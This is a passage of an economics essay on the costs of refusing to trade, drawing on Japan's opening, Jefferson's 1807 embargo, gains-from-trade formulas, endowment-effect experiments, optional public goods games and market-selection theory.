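About two-thirds of the measured gain comes from woollen cloth and muskets. Japan had no sheep, and its weapons had hardly improved for two hundred years. Bernhofen and Brown estimated what these goods were worth while Japan was closed by using the prices of the small amounts the Dutch sold there. For woollens, those prices were between two and a half and nearly five times the price in Canton. The estimate therefore relies heavily on a few old prices, but it's plausible that a closed country loses most on things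 it can't make for itself.

In 1971, J. Richard Huber had made a much larger estimate, claiming that opening to trade may have raised Japan's real income by as much as 65 per cent. Bernhofen and Brown object that he looked at urban wages instead of the whole country's income, and that later research found little or no rise in those wages. They add that his comparison ran to the late 1870s, when Japan had begun to import Western technology, so it mixed the benefits of that technology with the benefits of exchanging silk for cloth.

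Their second objection is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the gains from exchange. But someone judging a refusal rule would want to count the machines too, since a refuser can't buy those either. Bernhofen and Brown think these longer-run effects of trade probably matter much more for national income than the gains they measured.

### The American embargo of 1807–09

The United States stopped trading partly to protect itself. During the Napoleonic Wars, the British navy regularly seized American ships and cargoes and forced American sailors into its service, and the French did similar things on a smaller scale. In December 1807, at President Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in the United States. Jefferson also hoped losing American trade would make Britain change its policy.

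Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, estimates the cost from monthly prices. Americans could no longer sell their cotton, flour, tobacco and rice abroad, so the domestic prices of these goods fell by about 27 per cent. The prices of imported goods rose by about 33 per cent. Irwin first calculates what the trade of 1807 would have been worth at these new prices.

| Step | Millions of dollars |
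|---|---|
| Imports of 1807, at embargo prices (85.1 × 1.33) | 113.2 |
| Exports and shipping services of 1807, at embargo prices (90.8 × 0.73) | −66.3 |
| Customs revenue from goods that still arrived | −7.7 |
| Adjustment for the trade imbalance | −1.5 |
| Saved by producers who switched to other goods | −2.3 |
| Saved by consumers who switched to other goods | −2.3 |
| Cost of the embargo | 33.1 |

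This is 4.9 per cent of the $680 million that the country produced in 1807. Irwin had no figures for the price of shipping services, so he assumed that it fell as much as the price of exports. He also had no data on consumption, so he assumed that consumers saved as much by switching as producers did. The cost would be 5.5 per cent if neither group could switch at all, and 4.2 per cent if both saved twice as much by switching. In a 2001 working paper with the same title, he had put the cost at about 8 per cent.

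Exports and shipping made up about 13 per cent of national product in 1807, but the country lost much less than that because people had other uses for their goods and land. Farmers who can't export their flour can eat it, sell it to a neighbour for less, or grow something else next year.

The embargo didn't end all trade. American ships already abroad could bring goods home, and customs officials recorded $45 million of imports for domestic use in 1808, down from $85 million the year before. The 1808 figure includes almost three months before the embargo, because the official year began in October. Irwin adds that trade was already restricted before 1807, so the embargo destroyed less than the full gains from free trade. But a permanent embargo would have given manufacturers more time to replace foreign goods.

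The embargo also shows how hard it can be to keep to a refusal rule. By the end of 1808, merchants were increasingly ignoring the law. The House of Representatives had voted 82 to 45 for the embargo, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping the law. Congress repealed it the next month, though Britain had not changed its policy.

### Estimating the cost for countries that still trade

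Few countries have ever closed their borders so completely. For the others, economists estimate what closing would cost from what people buy now. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, show that a whole family of trade models leads to the same formula:

share of real income lost by closing = 1 − λ^(1/ε).

Here λ is the share of spending that goes on home goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how easily people replace foreign goods with home goods. If ε is 5, a 1 per cent rise in the relative cost of foreign goods reduces the ratio of foreign to home spending by about 5 per cent.

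The formula is easiest to derive in a model where each country makes one good and each worker makes one unit of it. The home good then costs as much as a worker earns, w. If P is the price of the mixed basket of home and foreign goods that people buy, a worker's real income is w/P. When the elasticity is constant, the share of spending on home goods is

λ = (w/P)^(−ε), so w/P = λ^(−1/ε).

Closing the border raises λ to 1 and lowers real income from λ^(−1/ε) to 1. The ratio of the two incomes gives the formula. The reasoning is that people buy many foreign goods only if those goods are a good deal, so we can infer how good the deal is from the share they buy and the elasticity.

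In 2000, imports made up about 7 per cent of American spending. Using trade elasticities between 5 and 10, Arkolakis and colleagues calculate that closing the border would have cost the United States between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent of its real income. In *The US Gains from Trade*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018) repeat the exercise with data for 2014, when the import share was about 8 per cent. At an elasticity of 5, they find that the United States would lose 1.7 per cent of its real income and Belgium 7.7 per cent. The Belgian figure implies that home goods make up about 67 per cent of Belgium's spending, and the rest of this table is calculated from that share.

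| Trade elasticity | United States (λ = 0.92) | Belgium (λ = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 12 | 0.7% | 3.3% |

The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists mostly estimate by comparing how much countries buy from different foreign suppliers. But the cost of closing a border depends on how well home goods can replace all foreign goods at once, which may be harder than replacing French wine with Italian.

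### Why later estimates are larger

The simple formula also treats all imports alike. Suppose imports make up 8 per cent of a country's spending, and they are all medicines, on which people spend a tenth of their money. The country then imports 80 per cent of its medicines and nothing else. If people always spend a tenth of their money on medicines, closing the border costs

1 − 0.2^(0.1/5) = 3.2 per cent

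at an elasticity of 5, about twice what the simple formula gives for the same import share. If the elasticity for medicines is only 2, the cost is 7.7 per cent.

Levchenko and Zhang found that formulas that ignore such differences between industries can understate the gains from trade by up to two-thirds. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare report that the estimate for the United States in 2008 rises from 1.8 to 4.4 per cent when the model has many industries, and to 8.3 per cent when it also lets firms buy materials and parts from abroad.

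Some goods counted as domestic contain foreign parts, such as an American car with a German transmission. Counting all the foreign work that goes into what Americans buy raises the import share for 2014 from about 8 to 11.4 per cent. By the simple formula, with an elasticity of 5, this would raise the estimated loss from not trading from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent.

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare estimate that ending all foreign trade would cost the United States 2 to 8 per cent of national income. They think their estimates would be too low for countries with few natural resources, because a country without oil can't easily replace imported oil. Losses may also be larger just after a border closes, since workers take time to move to the industries that need them. But Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare don't find that growth, imperfect competition and similar complications make the estimates systematically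 too low.

### Why an individual refuser would lose more

A country that closes its borders still has a lot of domestic trade. Japan had around 30 million people in the 1840s, and Bernhofen and Brown describe competitive markets in which farmers grew silk, tea and cotton for sale. During the American embargo, the tonnage of ships in the coastal trade rose by 23 per cent, as owners moved ships from foreign routes to domestic ones. If Jones refuses every trade, she gives up domestic trade as well as foreign trade.

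The difference between the United States and Belgium also suggests that smaller economies lose more by not trading. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare attribute America's low import share partly to the size of its economy, because a large country can do more of its trading at home. A town would lose proportionally more than Belgium by closing itself off, and a household would lose even more.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much more for a household that provides a tenth of what it consumes, for example by cooking and growing vegetables, and buys the rest. Refusing all trades would cost it 37 per cent of its real income at an elasticity of 5 and 68 per cent at an elasticity of 2. As the share it provides for itself approaches zero, the loss approaches 100 per cent at any elasticity.

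These figures are only an illustration, because nobody estimated the elasticities for households, and they are probably too low. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare warn that demand for imports may be much less elastic when a country is nearly closed. The same is surely true of a household, since it can grow its own tomatoes but can't make its own antibiotics.

The country estimates could overstate the loss for someone like Jones because they assume that buyers' choices reveal what is good for them. Bernhofen and Brown rely on the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if someone chooses one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she never chooses the second when she could afford the first. An agent going round a preference cycle can violate this axiom, and some of its trades will then be losses. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare note that in theory a country with a badly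 enough distorted economy could be better off closed. But cyclic preferences would make a household better off not trading only if exploiters took more from it than it gained from buying food, medicine and everything else it can't make.

### The mugs that stayed with their owners

Countries stop trading because governments order it, but people in experiments turn down trades by choice, even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs, which sold for $6 at the campus bookshop, to half of a class of 44 students at Cornell University. The owners could then sell their mugs to the other students.

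In theory, about half the mugs should change hands. If trading is easy, the 22 students who like the mug most should end up with the 22 mugs. Since the experimenters gave the mugs out at random, about 11 of those students start without one, and each should buy one from someone who likes it less.

The students had four chances to trade, one of which would count. They made four trades in the first market, one in the second, and two in each of the others. The typical owner wouldn't sell for less than $5.25, while the typical buyer wouldn't pay more than $2.25 to $2.75. The students had first practised with tokens that had a fixed cash value, and they traded those as often as theory predicted, so general confusion about the market can't explain the result.

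People demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and his colleagues tested this by adding a group of choosers, who could take either a mug or a sum of money. Choosers and owners both went home with either a mug or cash, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the typical chooser preferred the cash once it exceeded $3.12. Buyers, who had to spend their own money, would pay $2.87. Most of the gap between owners and buyers therefore came from owners' reluctance to part with the mug.

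People also refuse simple swaps. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989), Knetsch gave some students a mug and offered to exchange it for a chocolate bar, and 89 per cent kept the mug. Of those who started with the chocolate, 90 per cent kept the chocolate. A third group could choose either one, and 56 per cent took the mug.

Such people behave as if they had a large reserve margin. Across the four mug markets, students made 9 trades, while theory predicted 44, so about 80 per cent of the expected trades didn't happen. If the possible gains were spread as evenly as in the earlier stream of offers, and the missing trades had the smallest gains, the students would have lost about 64 per cent of the possible gains. This also assumes that owning a mug didn't really make it more valuable to them.

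### Does trading experience remove the reluctance?

The economist John List tested people who trade for pleasure or a living. At a sports card show, he gave each participant one of two pieces of sports memorabilia of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. As with the mugs, about half should have wanted to swap. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), he reports that about 45 per cent of professional dealers swapped, but only 23 per cent of ordinary visitors did. Among the visitors, 47 per cent of frequent traders swapped, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

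This doesn't prove that experience made the difference, because people who are less attached to their possessions may be more likely to take up trading. List therefore followed some participants over time, and in later work he randomly gave some people incentives to trade. Those who gained experience became more willing to swap. He also found in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (2004) that experienced card traders were willing to exchange mugs and chocolate bars, so what they had learned seemed to carry over to goods they didn't normally trade.

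An agent that refuses every trade because it is bad at judging offers never gets the practice that might make it better. A small trading budget would let it practice while limiting its losses.

### Preference or procedure

Economists disagree about whether the mug owners really valued their mugs more or only appeared to because of how the experiments were run. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, argued that many participants misunderstood the procedure. Experimenters often ask an owner for the lowest price she would accept, then draw a price at random and buy the mug at that price if it is at least as high as hers. She does best to answer truthfully, because naming a higher price can only lose her sales she would have wanted. But someone used to haggling may name a high price out of habit.

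Plott and Zeiler explained the procedure at length, gave participants paid practice, and kept their answers anonymous. Owners then asked no more for their mugs than buyers offered. In a later study of simple swaps, Plott and Zeiler also changed how they handed out the goods, because participants may see a mug handed to them by the experimenter as a gift or as a hint that it is the better item. With these changes, participants' reluctance to swap largely disappeared.

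Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the pricing experiment in 2011. They also found no gap for mugs, but even under the same careful procedure, people asked more for lottery tickets than they would pay for them. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Lotteries may be a better guide than mugs to trades in general, since taking a job or buying a used car also has an uncertain outcome.

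The answer determines whether the owners lost anything. Suppose a student would have paid $3 for a mug but values it at $5.25 once she has it. She is right to turn down $4, and her opportunity cost is zero. If she still values it at $3 and asked for $5.25 only to bargain, turning down $4 means missing a gain of $1. Her refusal looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell what refused trades cost just by counting them.

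### Offers that look too generous

People sometimes refuse an offer because it is too good. Andrew Vonasch, Reyhane Mofradidoost and Kurt Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, report ten studies with 4,205 participants. In one, they offered people a cookie, either free or with $2 for eating it. Fewer people ate the cookie when they were offered the money. The paper attributes such refusals to phantom costs, which are hidden drawbacks that people imagine to explain the generosity, such as something wrong with the cookie.

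People can be more willing to accept a generous offer when they are given a reason for it. For example, participants found a very cheap flight more attractive when they learned that the seats were uncomfortable, because they then had less reason to imagine a worse drawback.

Suspicion of generous offers can be sensible. Suppose an agent loses $20 if it accepts an offer that turns out to be a trick. An ordinary offer earns it $1 if honest and has a 1 per cent chance of being a trick, so accepting is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $20 = $0.79 on average. A generous offer earns it $3 if honest but has a 20 per cent chance of being a trick, so accepting is worth 0.8 × $3 − 0.2 × $20 = −$1.60 on average. The agent should accept the ordinary offer and decline the generous one.

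But this wouldn't save Jones from Mr Whippee, because each of his swaps seems to gain her only fifty cents, too little to make her suspicious. It might instead make her turn down her neighbour's generous offer for the bicycle. If the neighbour explained that her own bicycle had just been stolen, Jones would probably sell, whereas a refuser would keep the bicycle whatever the neighbour said.

People in these experiments gave up only a few dollars, a chocolate bar or a cookie by refusing to trade, and they could still buy lunch afterwards. Their choices show that people refuse more trades than simple theory predicts, but not what would happen to someone who refused every trade, including buying food.

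## Whether refusers survive in games of cooperation

Evolutionary game theorists study which strategies survive by modelling agents who play a game, compare their earnings and tend to copy whoever earned more. Refusers disappear from such a model if they always earn less than somebody else.

### A game that players can decline

In a public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by a number r and divides it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, add the option of declining to play. They repeatedly draw N players at random from a large population, in which everyone follows one of three strategies:

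- Cooperators take part and pay in one dollar.
- Defectors take part and pay nothing.
- Loners stay out and receive a fixed income, s, whatever the others do.

In this game, a loner is a refuser. It receives s, which is more than the zero that each player gets in a group of defectors but less than the r − 1 that each gets in a group of cooperators. If only one player is willing to take part, the game does not take place and that player also receives s.

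Suppose N is 5, r is 3 and s is $1. If all five players cooperate, each gets back $3, for a profit of $2. If one of them defects, the pool pays everyone $2.40, so the defector makes $2.40 and the cooperators make $1.40 each. A dollar paid into the pool returns only 60 cents to the player who paid it, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. But if all five defect, they make nothing and would have done better as loners.

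If three of the five players stay out, each dollar paid into the pool returns $1.50 to the payer, so a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does. Two cooperators make $2 each, and two defectors make nothing. In a mixed pair, the defector makes $1.50 and the cooperator only 50 cents, but if half of the willing players are cooperators, cooperators average $1.25 across all pairs and defectors 75 cents.

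Groups of different sizes form by chance, and Hauert and colleagues give formulas for average earnings across all of them. With the same N, r and s, the formulas give these results for three populations.

| Cooperators / defectors / loners | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | A loner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | $1.74 | $2.07 | $1.00 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | −$0.07 | $0.26 | $1.00 |
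| 10% / 10% / 80% | $1.10 | $0.90 | $1.00 |

Defectors do best among cooperators, loners do best among defectors, and cooperators do best among loners, as in the game of rock, paper, scissors.

### Why the population goes round in circles

In the simplest version of the model, a player occasionally compares its earnings with those of someone chosen at random. If the other player earned more, it copies that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Each strategy's share of the population then changes according to

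growth rate of its share = its average earnings − the population's average earnings.

When most players cooperate, defectors spread. Once defectors are common, players switch to staying out. The groups that still form are small, so cooperators earn the most and spread, until the groups are large enough for defectors to take advantage of cooperators again.

This cycle continues only if r is greater than 2. A contributor in a pair, the smallest possible group, gets back r/2 of each dollar, so if r is 2 or less, contributing isn't profitable even there. At those values of r, cooperation appears in brief bursts, and the population always returns to a state where almost nobody takes part. If r is between 2 and N, all three strategies coexist. In the example, the population circles around a mix of about 46 per cent loners, 27 per cent cooperators and 27 per cent defectors.

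The loner's income also has to be positive. If staying out left an agent worse off than joining a group of defectors, perhaps because it couldn't feed itself, defectors would have no reason to leave the game. The result therefore applies to a refuser only if it can live on what it already has or can make. The loners in these models can also still trade outside the game. In the hunting example from a later paper by Hauert and his colleagues, those who stay out of the hunt collect mushrooms, and a mushroom collector may trade with her neighbours in everything else. An agent that refused those trades too would probably have a much lower s.

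### What the loner gives up

If a share f of the participants are cooperators, participants make f × (r − 1) each on average. Taking part therefore beats staying out, on average, when

f > s / (r − 1).

This is another form of the break-even share of exploiters from the earlier examples. When r is 3 and s is $1, a player gains a dollar, compared with staying out, by joining a group of cooperators and loses a dollar by joining a group of defectors, so joining breaks even when the two kinds of group are equally likely.

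In the population with 80 per cent cooperators, a loner earns 74 cents less than it would by cooperating and $1.07 less than it would by defecting. It gives up nothing in the population with 80 per cent defectors, and ten cents when most players are loners.

Over a whole cycle, these differences cancel out. Each strategy's share returns to where it began, so its growth rate must average zero, and its average earnings must equal the population's. Loners always earn s, so the other two strategies must average s as well. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001) write in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* that "in the long run, no one does better or worse than the loners".

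Refusing still has an opportunity cost, because an agent can switch strategies. Suppose the three populations in the table each lasted equally long. An agent that always stayed out would average $1.00. One that stayed out among defectors and cooperated the rest of the time would average $1.28, and one that also defected whenever defecting paid more would average $1.39. But to switch like this, an agent has to know who else is in the population.

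In this model, making the venture more productive (raising r) only attracts defectors, so participants end up no better off than loners. The average share of cooperators among participants is s/(r − 1), where s is a loner's income. With s at $1, that share falls from a half to a third if r rises from 3 to 4. A better alternative to taking part has the opposite effect. If s rises from $1 to $1.50 while r stays at 3, the share of cooperators rises from a half to three quarters, because players won't join unless they can expect more of their partners to cooperate.

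This result depends on players meeting and copying each other at random. Hauert and colleagues also place players on a grid, where they meet and copy only their neighbours. When s is $1, cooperators on the grid survive whenever r is above 2, but without the option of staying out they need an r of about 3.9. When r is above about 4.17, clusters of cooperators do so well that the loners die out. When r is low, the population's average earnings can fall below s, so everyone would have been better off if nobody had been able to play.

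Chance matters more in a small population. According to *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates* (2008), random fluctuations can widen the cycle until one strategy, usually the loners', takes over. But loners can't easily keep cooperators out. In the model in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with, so it earns the same as they do and is as likely to be copied as to disappear. If a second cooperator appears, the two can play together and earn more than the loners. The cooperators therefore take over with a probability of one half.

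### Students and bacteria

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski tested the theory on people in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (2003). Semmann's doctoral thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), describes how 280 biology students played in twenty groups of 14. In each round, a computer picked six students from a group. Each could stay out and receive €1.25, or join without knowing how many others would. Those who joined then decided whether to pay €1.25 into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.6.

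For the first seven rounds, the students saw invented results in which one strategy was much more common than the others. From the eighth round on, they saw real results. The most popular strategy in the eighth round was the one the theory predicted, whichever one had seemed common before. Over the next fifty rounds, when the most popular strategy changed, it changed in the predicted direction more often than in the other direction. Averaged over many rounds, the results were also fairly close to the theory.

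| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students who stayed out | At least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among those who joined | 38% | 43% |
| Average earnings from cooperating | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Average earnings from defecting | €1.25 | €1.46 |

Staying out earned €1.25 a round, 21 cents less than defecting and 7 cents less than cooperating, though the second difference could be due to chance. Semmann suggests that defectors did well because there were fewer of them than the theory predicts.

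The experiment had no group of students who were forced to play, so Semmann relies on a comparison with other public goods experiments. Contributions in those usually fall close to zero after several rounds. Here they didn't, and Semmann concludes that the option not to play helped cooperation. The students could also change their minds every round. Their choices show that people often refuse to take part when they expect to be cheated, but there may have been few refusers among them, meaning students who declined every time.

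Some *Pseudomonas* bacteria release iron-gathering molecules called siderophores, which nearby cells can also use. Strains that use these molecules without making them would normally displace the strains that make them. *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity* reports that the two coexisted when researchers added a loner strain, which relies on its own siderophore. New strains then evolved that exploited the loner's siderophore, much as a thief can still rob a refuser, but the original two continued to coexist. The paper's model predicts that loners maintain this coexistence only if bacteria share siderophores mainly with close neighbours.

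### Who stays out

In the public goods model, whether people stay out doesn't depend on what they would have done if they had joined. In *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) consider what happens if cooperators are more willing to play than defectors. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

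Suppose two honest players who meet gain $2 each, and two cheats who meet lose $2 each. If an honest player meets a cheat, the cheat gains $3 and the honest player loses $3. Half the population is honest, and people meet at random.

| Who agrees to play | Honest player's average per meeting | Cheat's average per meeting | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because they have to | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | $0.00 |
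| Honest players 80% of the time, cheats 20% | +$0.40 | +$0.20 | +$0.30 |
| Honest players 20% of the time, cheats 80% | −$0.20 | −$0.40 | −$0.30 |

In the table, a meeting scores zero if either player declines. In the second row, honest players mostly meet each other, so the option to decline raises total welfare and leaves them ahead of the cheats. They don't need to recognise cheats for this to happen. It may be enough that people expect others to behave as they would, because someone who plans to cheat is then more afraid of being cheated.

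A refuser's effect on other players depends on what it would have done if it had joined. A refuser that would have cheated helps the others by staying out. But if honest players are the ones who stay out, the population becomes poorer because those who remain have worse partners on average.

There is some evidence that the favourable case is the usual one. Hauert and colleagues remark that total welfare rose in the few experiments that let people decline to play a prisoner's dilemma.

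### When players have reputations

The public goods players are anonymous, so they can't avoid a known cheat. Reputation should make cooperation more common, so refusers would give up more by staying out. In another of Semmann's experiments, 120 students alternated between a public goods game and a game in which they could help another student after seeing how that student had behaved. Each student had two false names, only one of which carried their record into the helping game. Students contributed to the pool 63 to 66 per cent of the time under that name and 44 to 48 per cent of the time under the other.

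These students weren't allowed to stay out, so the experiment doesn't show what loners would have done. But such a difference in cooperation could change whether staying out is the better choice. If r is 3 and s is $1, participants average 90 cents each when 45 per cent of them cooperate, and $1.30 when 65 per cent do. Someone who stayed out would earn ten cents more than the average participant in the first case and thirty cents less in the second. Semmann predicts that without anonymity the cycles would weaken and might disappear, though he had not tested this.

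Groups can also use reputation to decide whom to admit. In computer simulations reported in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014) found that cooperation lasted if every existing member had to approve each newcomer, but not if anyone could join. They conclude that excluding people sustains cooperation and that the freedom to stay out does not. Their result is less favourable to loners than the earlier models, in which that freedom at least allows cooperation to return repeatedly. If groups keep cheats out, an honest agent risks little by joining one, so a refuser gives up most of the gains from cooperation for little protection.

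An agent that distrusts one group could join another instead of staying out of all of them. *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation* describes a model in which players choose between several public goods games. Similar cycles can arise in this model without any loners. But if cooperation doesn't develop in any of the games, the population can get stuck with defectors everywhere, because players have no safe income to fall back on. A loner's income offers a way out because it doesn't depend on anyone else.

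### When players can punish each other

In *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues added punishers, who pay into the pool and then fine each defector in their group. Each fine costs the defector $1 and the punisher 30 cents. With N, r and s as before, a defector who joins four punishers receives $2.40 from the pool and pays $4 in fines, so it loses $1.60, while each punisher makes $1.10.

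A single punisher among four defectors gets back 60 cents of its dollar and spends $1.20 fining the defectors, so it loses $1.60 while they lose only 40 cents each. Punishers therefore have trouble getting established among defectors. Loners solve this problem by displacing the defectors first. The few groups that form among loners are small and contain few defectors to fine, so punishers can start there and spread.

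Hauert and colleagues calculate how much time a population of 100 would spend on each strategy if players only rarely tried a new one at random. Almost everyone would then follow the same strategy at any moment. Each player makes $2 when all contribute, $1 when all stay out and nothing when all defect, so the time spent on each strategy also determines the population's average earnings.

| Rules | Time when all contribute | Time when all stay out | Time when all defect | Average earnings |
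|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players may stay out, no punishment | 39% | 48% | 13% | $1.26 |
| Players must take part, punishment allowed | 0% | – | 100% | $0.00 |
| Players may stay out, punishment allowed | 86% | 9% | 5% | $1.81 |
| Players may stay out, but punishers fine them for it | 64% | 28% | 8% | $1.56 |

Even without punishment, this population averages more than the loner's $1, so the rule that nobody beats the loners in the long run doesn't hold for every model. With punishment, the population averages $1.81 while a refuser still earns $1, so the refuser gives up much more than before. However, the cooperation depends on other players having refused at some point.

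*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* likewise describes loners in these models as rare but essential. They are needed repeatedly because punishers don't stay dominant. When there are no defectors to fine, ordinary cooperators earn as much as punishers and can replace them by chance. Defectors can then invade, and loners have to displace them before punishers can return.

The case for this role rests mostly on models. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, a more recent overview, presents the option to abstain as one possible explanation of how people came to punish cheats, and says the question is still much debated. The 2007 model also doesn't let defectors fine contributors. If it did, punishers might lose much of their advantage.

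Refusers earn less than contributors most of the time in this model, but the second row of the table shows that defectors win when everyone has to take part. Fining people for staying out is less drastic, but it also backfires. A punisher who appears among refusers has to pay to fine them, which makes it harder for punishers to get established. As a result, everyone stays out 28 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when refusers are not fined.

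## Whether refusers survive in competitive markets

In the public goods models, a strategy spreads because players copy whoever earns more. In a market, one kind of agent can grow richer than another without any copying, because traders who profit have more money for the next trade. Economists have argued since the 1950s that this process removes agents who make bad decisions. But most versions of the argument are about agents who lose their wealth by trading, which a refuser can't do.

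### Why badly run firms are supposed to disappear

The argument began as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. Critics said that managers have neither the information nor the tools to do this. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that managers don't need to calculate anything, because a firm that happens to maximise profits will prosper and expand, whatever its manager's reasons, while other firms will lose money and eventually close.

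Armen Alchian had made a weaker claim in 1950, that a firm needs only some profit to stay open and so has to do better only than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A lazy ice cream seller can stay in business if every other seller in town is lazy too.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe two ways losses could force a firm to close. It may run out of past profits to pay its bills, or investors may stop funding it. Both require expenses that the firm can't avoid. Suppose Mr Whippee becomes a refuser and stops selling ice cream. If he rents his shop, he will lose it when the lease ends. If he owns the shop and has no bills, he makes neither a profit nor a loss, and the shop can stay shut for as long as he can feed himself.

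The argument has problems even for firms that trade. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson built a model in which profit-maximising firms grow fastest and take over, but they assumed fixed prices and gave every firm the same technology. In 2002, Blume and Easley let prices respond to what firms do. A firm's profitability then depends on which other firms are large, and they found that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

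Maximising profits can also be dangerous when profits are uncertain. In Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's (1999) model, a firm that aims to pay its owners as much as possible over time caps its reserves and pays out the rest as dividends. Suppose ten bad years in a row would exhaust those reserves, and each year has a 40 per cent chance of being bad. The chance of ten bad years in a row is only about 1 in 9,500, but a firm that never builds larger reserves will eventually meet such a run. Firms that pay out less have some chance of surviving forever.

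### Falling behind without shrinking

An agent that grows more slowly than others may still be growing. Suppose two agents start with $100 each, and their wealth grows continuously at 2 and 1 per cent per period. After t periods, the slower agent's share of the total is

1 / (1 + e^(0.01t)).

| Periods | Faster agent's wealth | Slower agent's wealth | Slower agent's share | The same share of a fixed $200 |
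|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 50% | $100 |
| 100 | $739 | $272 | 27% | $54 |
| 300 | $40,343 | $2,009 | 4.7% | $9.49 |
| 500 | $2,202,647 | $14,841 | 0.7% | $1.34 |

After 500 periods the slower agent holds less than 1 per cent of the total, but it is 148 times as rich as when it started. If the total had stayed at $200, the same share would have left it with $1.34. A falling share makes an agent poorer only when the total doesn't grow enough to make up for it.

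Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, say that a trader vanishes if her consumption tends to zero. Most of their results concern economies in which total consumption stays within fixed limits, so a trader whose share tends to zero also vanishes. In the growing economy of the table, the slower agent doesn't vanish, even though its share tends to zero.

### How people with wrong beliefs lose their wealth

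Most research on market selection is about investors who disagree about the odds. Suppose each day is equally likely to be wet or dry. Alice believes this, but Bob thinks 70 per cent of days are wet. Each has $60 to spend on tickets that pay $1 if tomorrow is wet and tickets that pay $1 if it is dry. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides the money in proportion to their own probabilities.

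Alice spends $30 on each kind of ticket, while Bob spends $42 on wet tickets and $18 on dry ones. Together they spend $72 of their $120 on wet tickets, so wet tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets cost 40 cents. If it rains, Alice gets back $50 and Bob $70. If it stays dry, Alice gets $75 and Bob $45.

Bob gains on wet days but loses more on dry ones. After one wet day and one dry day, in either order, Alice has 1.19 times as much as Bob. If half of the next hundred days are wet, she will have about 6,100 times as much. The price of a wet ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it moves towards 50 cents as she comes to own nearly everything.

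Bob could make up for his mistake by saving more. In these models a trader's discount factor, β, measures how much she cares about the next period compared with the present one, and a trader with logarithmic utility saves a share β of her wealth. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ p(s) × ln(p(s)/b(s)),

where p(s) is the true probability of state s and b(s) is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct, and for Bob it is about 0.087. A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes. If Alice saves 90 per cent of her wealth each day, Bob can outlast her by saving more than about 98.2 per cent.

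Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000, for one kind of economy, that if some traders have correct beliefs and all traders are equally patient, only those with correct beliefs survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to every allocation in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. These include any equilibrium with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event.

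Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in these economies, as long as total resources are bounded. If the economy grows fast enough, a trader with less accurate beliefs can end up with almost everything because her appetite for further consumption fades more slowly as she gets richer. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that such differences in preferences can also matter when total resources are bounded but each trader is tiny, because her consumption can then grow without limit.

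Blume and Easley's explanation of the main result also shows why it doesn't apply to refusers. Bob is certain that about 70 per cent of days will be wet in the long run, so he trades Alice everything he would own if only half were wet, in exchange for more if he is right. Half the days turn out wet, and Bob is left with nothing because of a trade that a refuser would not have made.

### An agent that lives on its own harvest

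In the main model, every trader receives an endowment of goods each period, such as a harvest. When Bob vanishes, his fields still produce grain, but the grain goes to Alice because he sold it in advance.

A refuser eats its own harvest. As long as its harvests don't dwindle towards nothing, it survives by Blume and Easley's definition, however inaccurate its beliefs are. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which covers only economies where people have made every trade that could benefit them all. An economy containing a refuser usually has some of those trades left to make.

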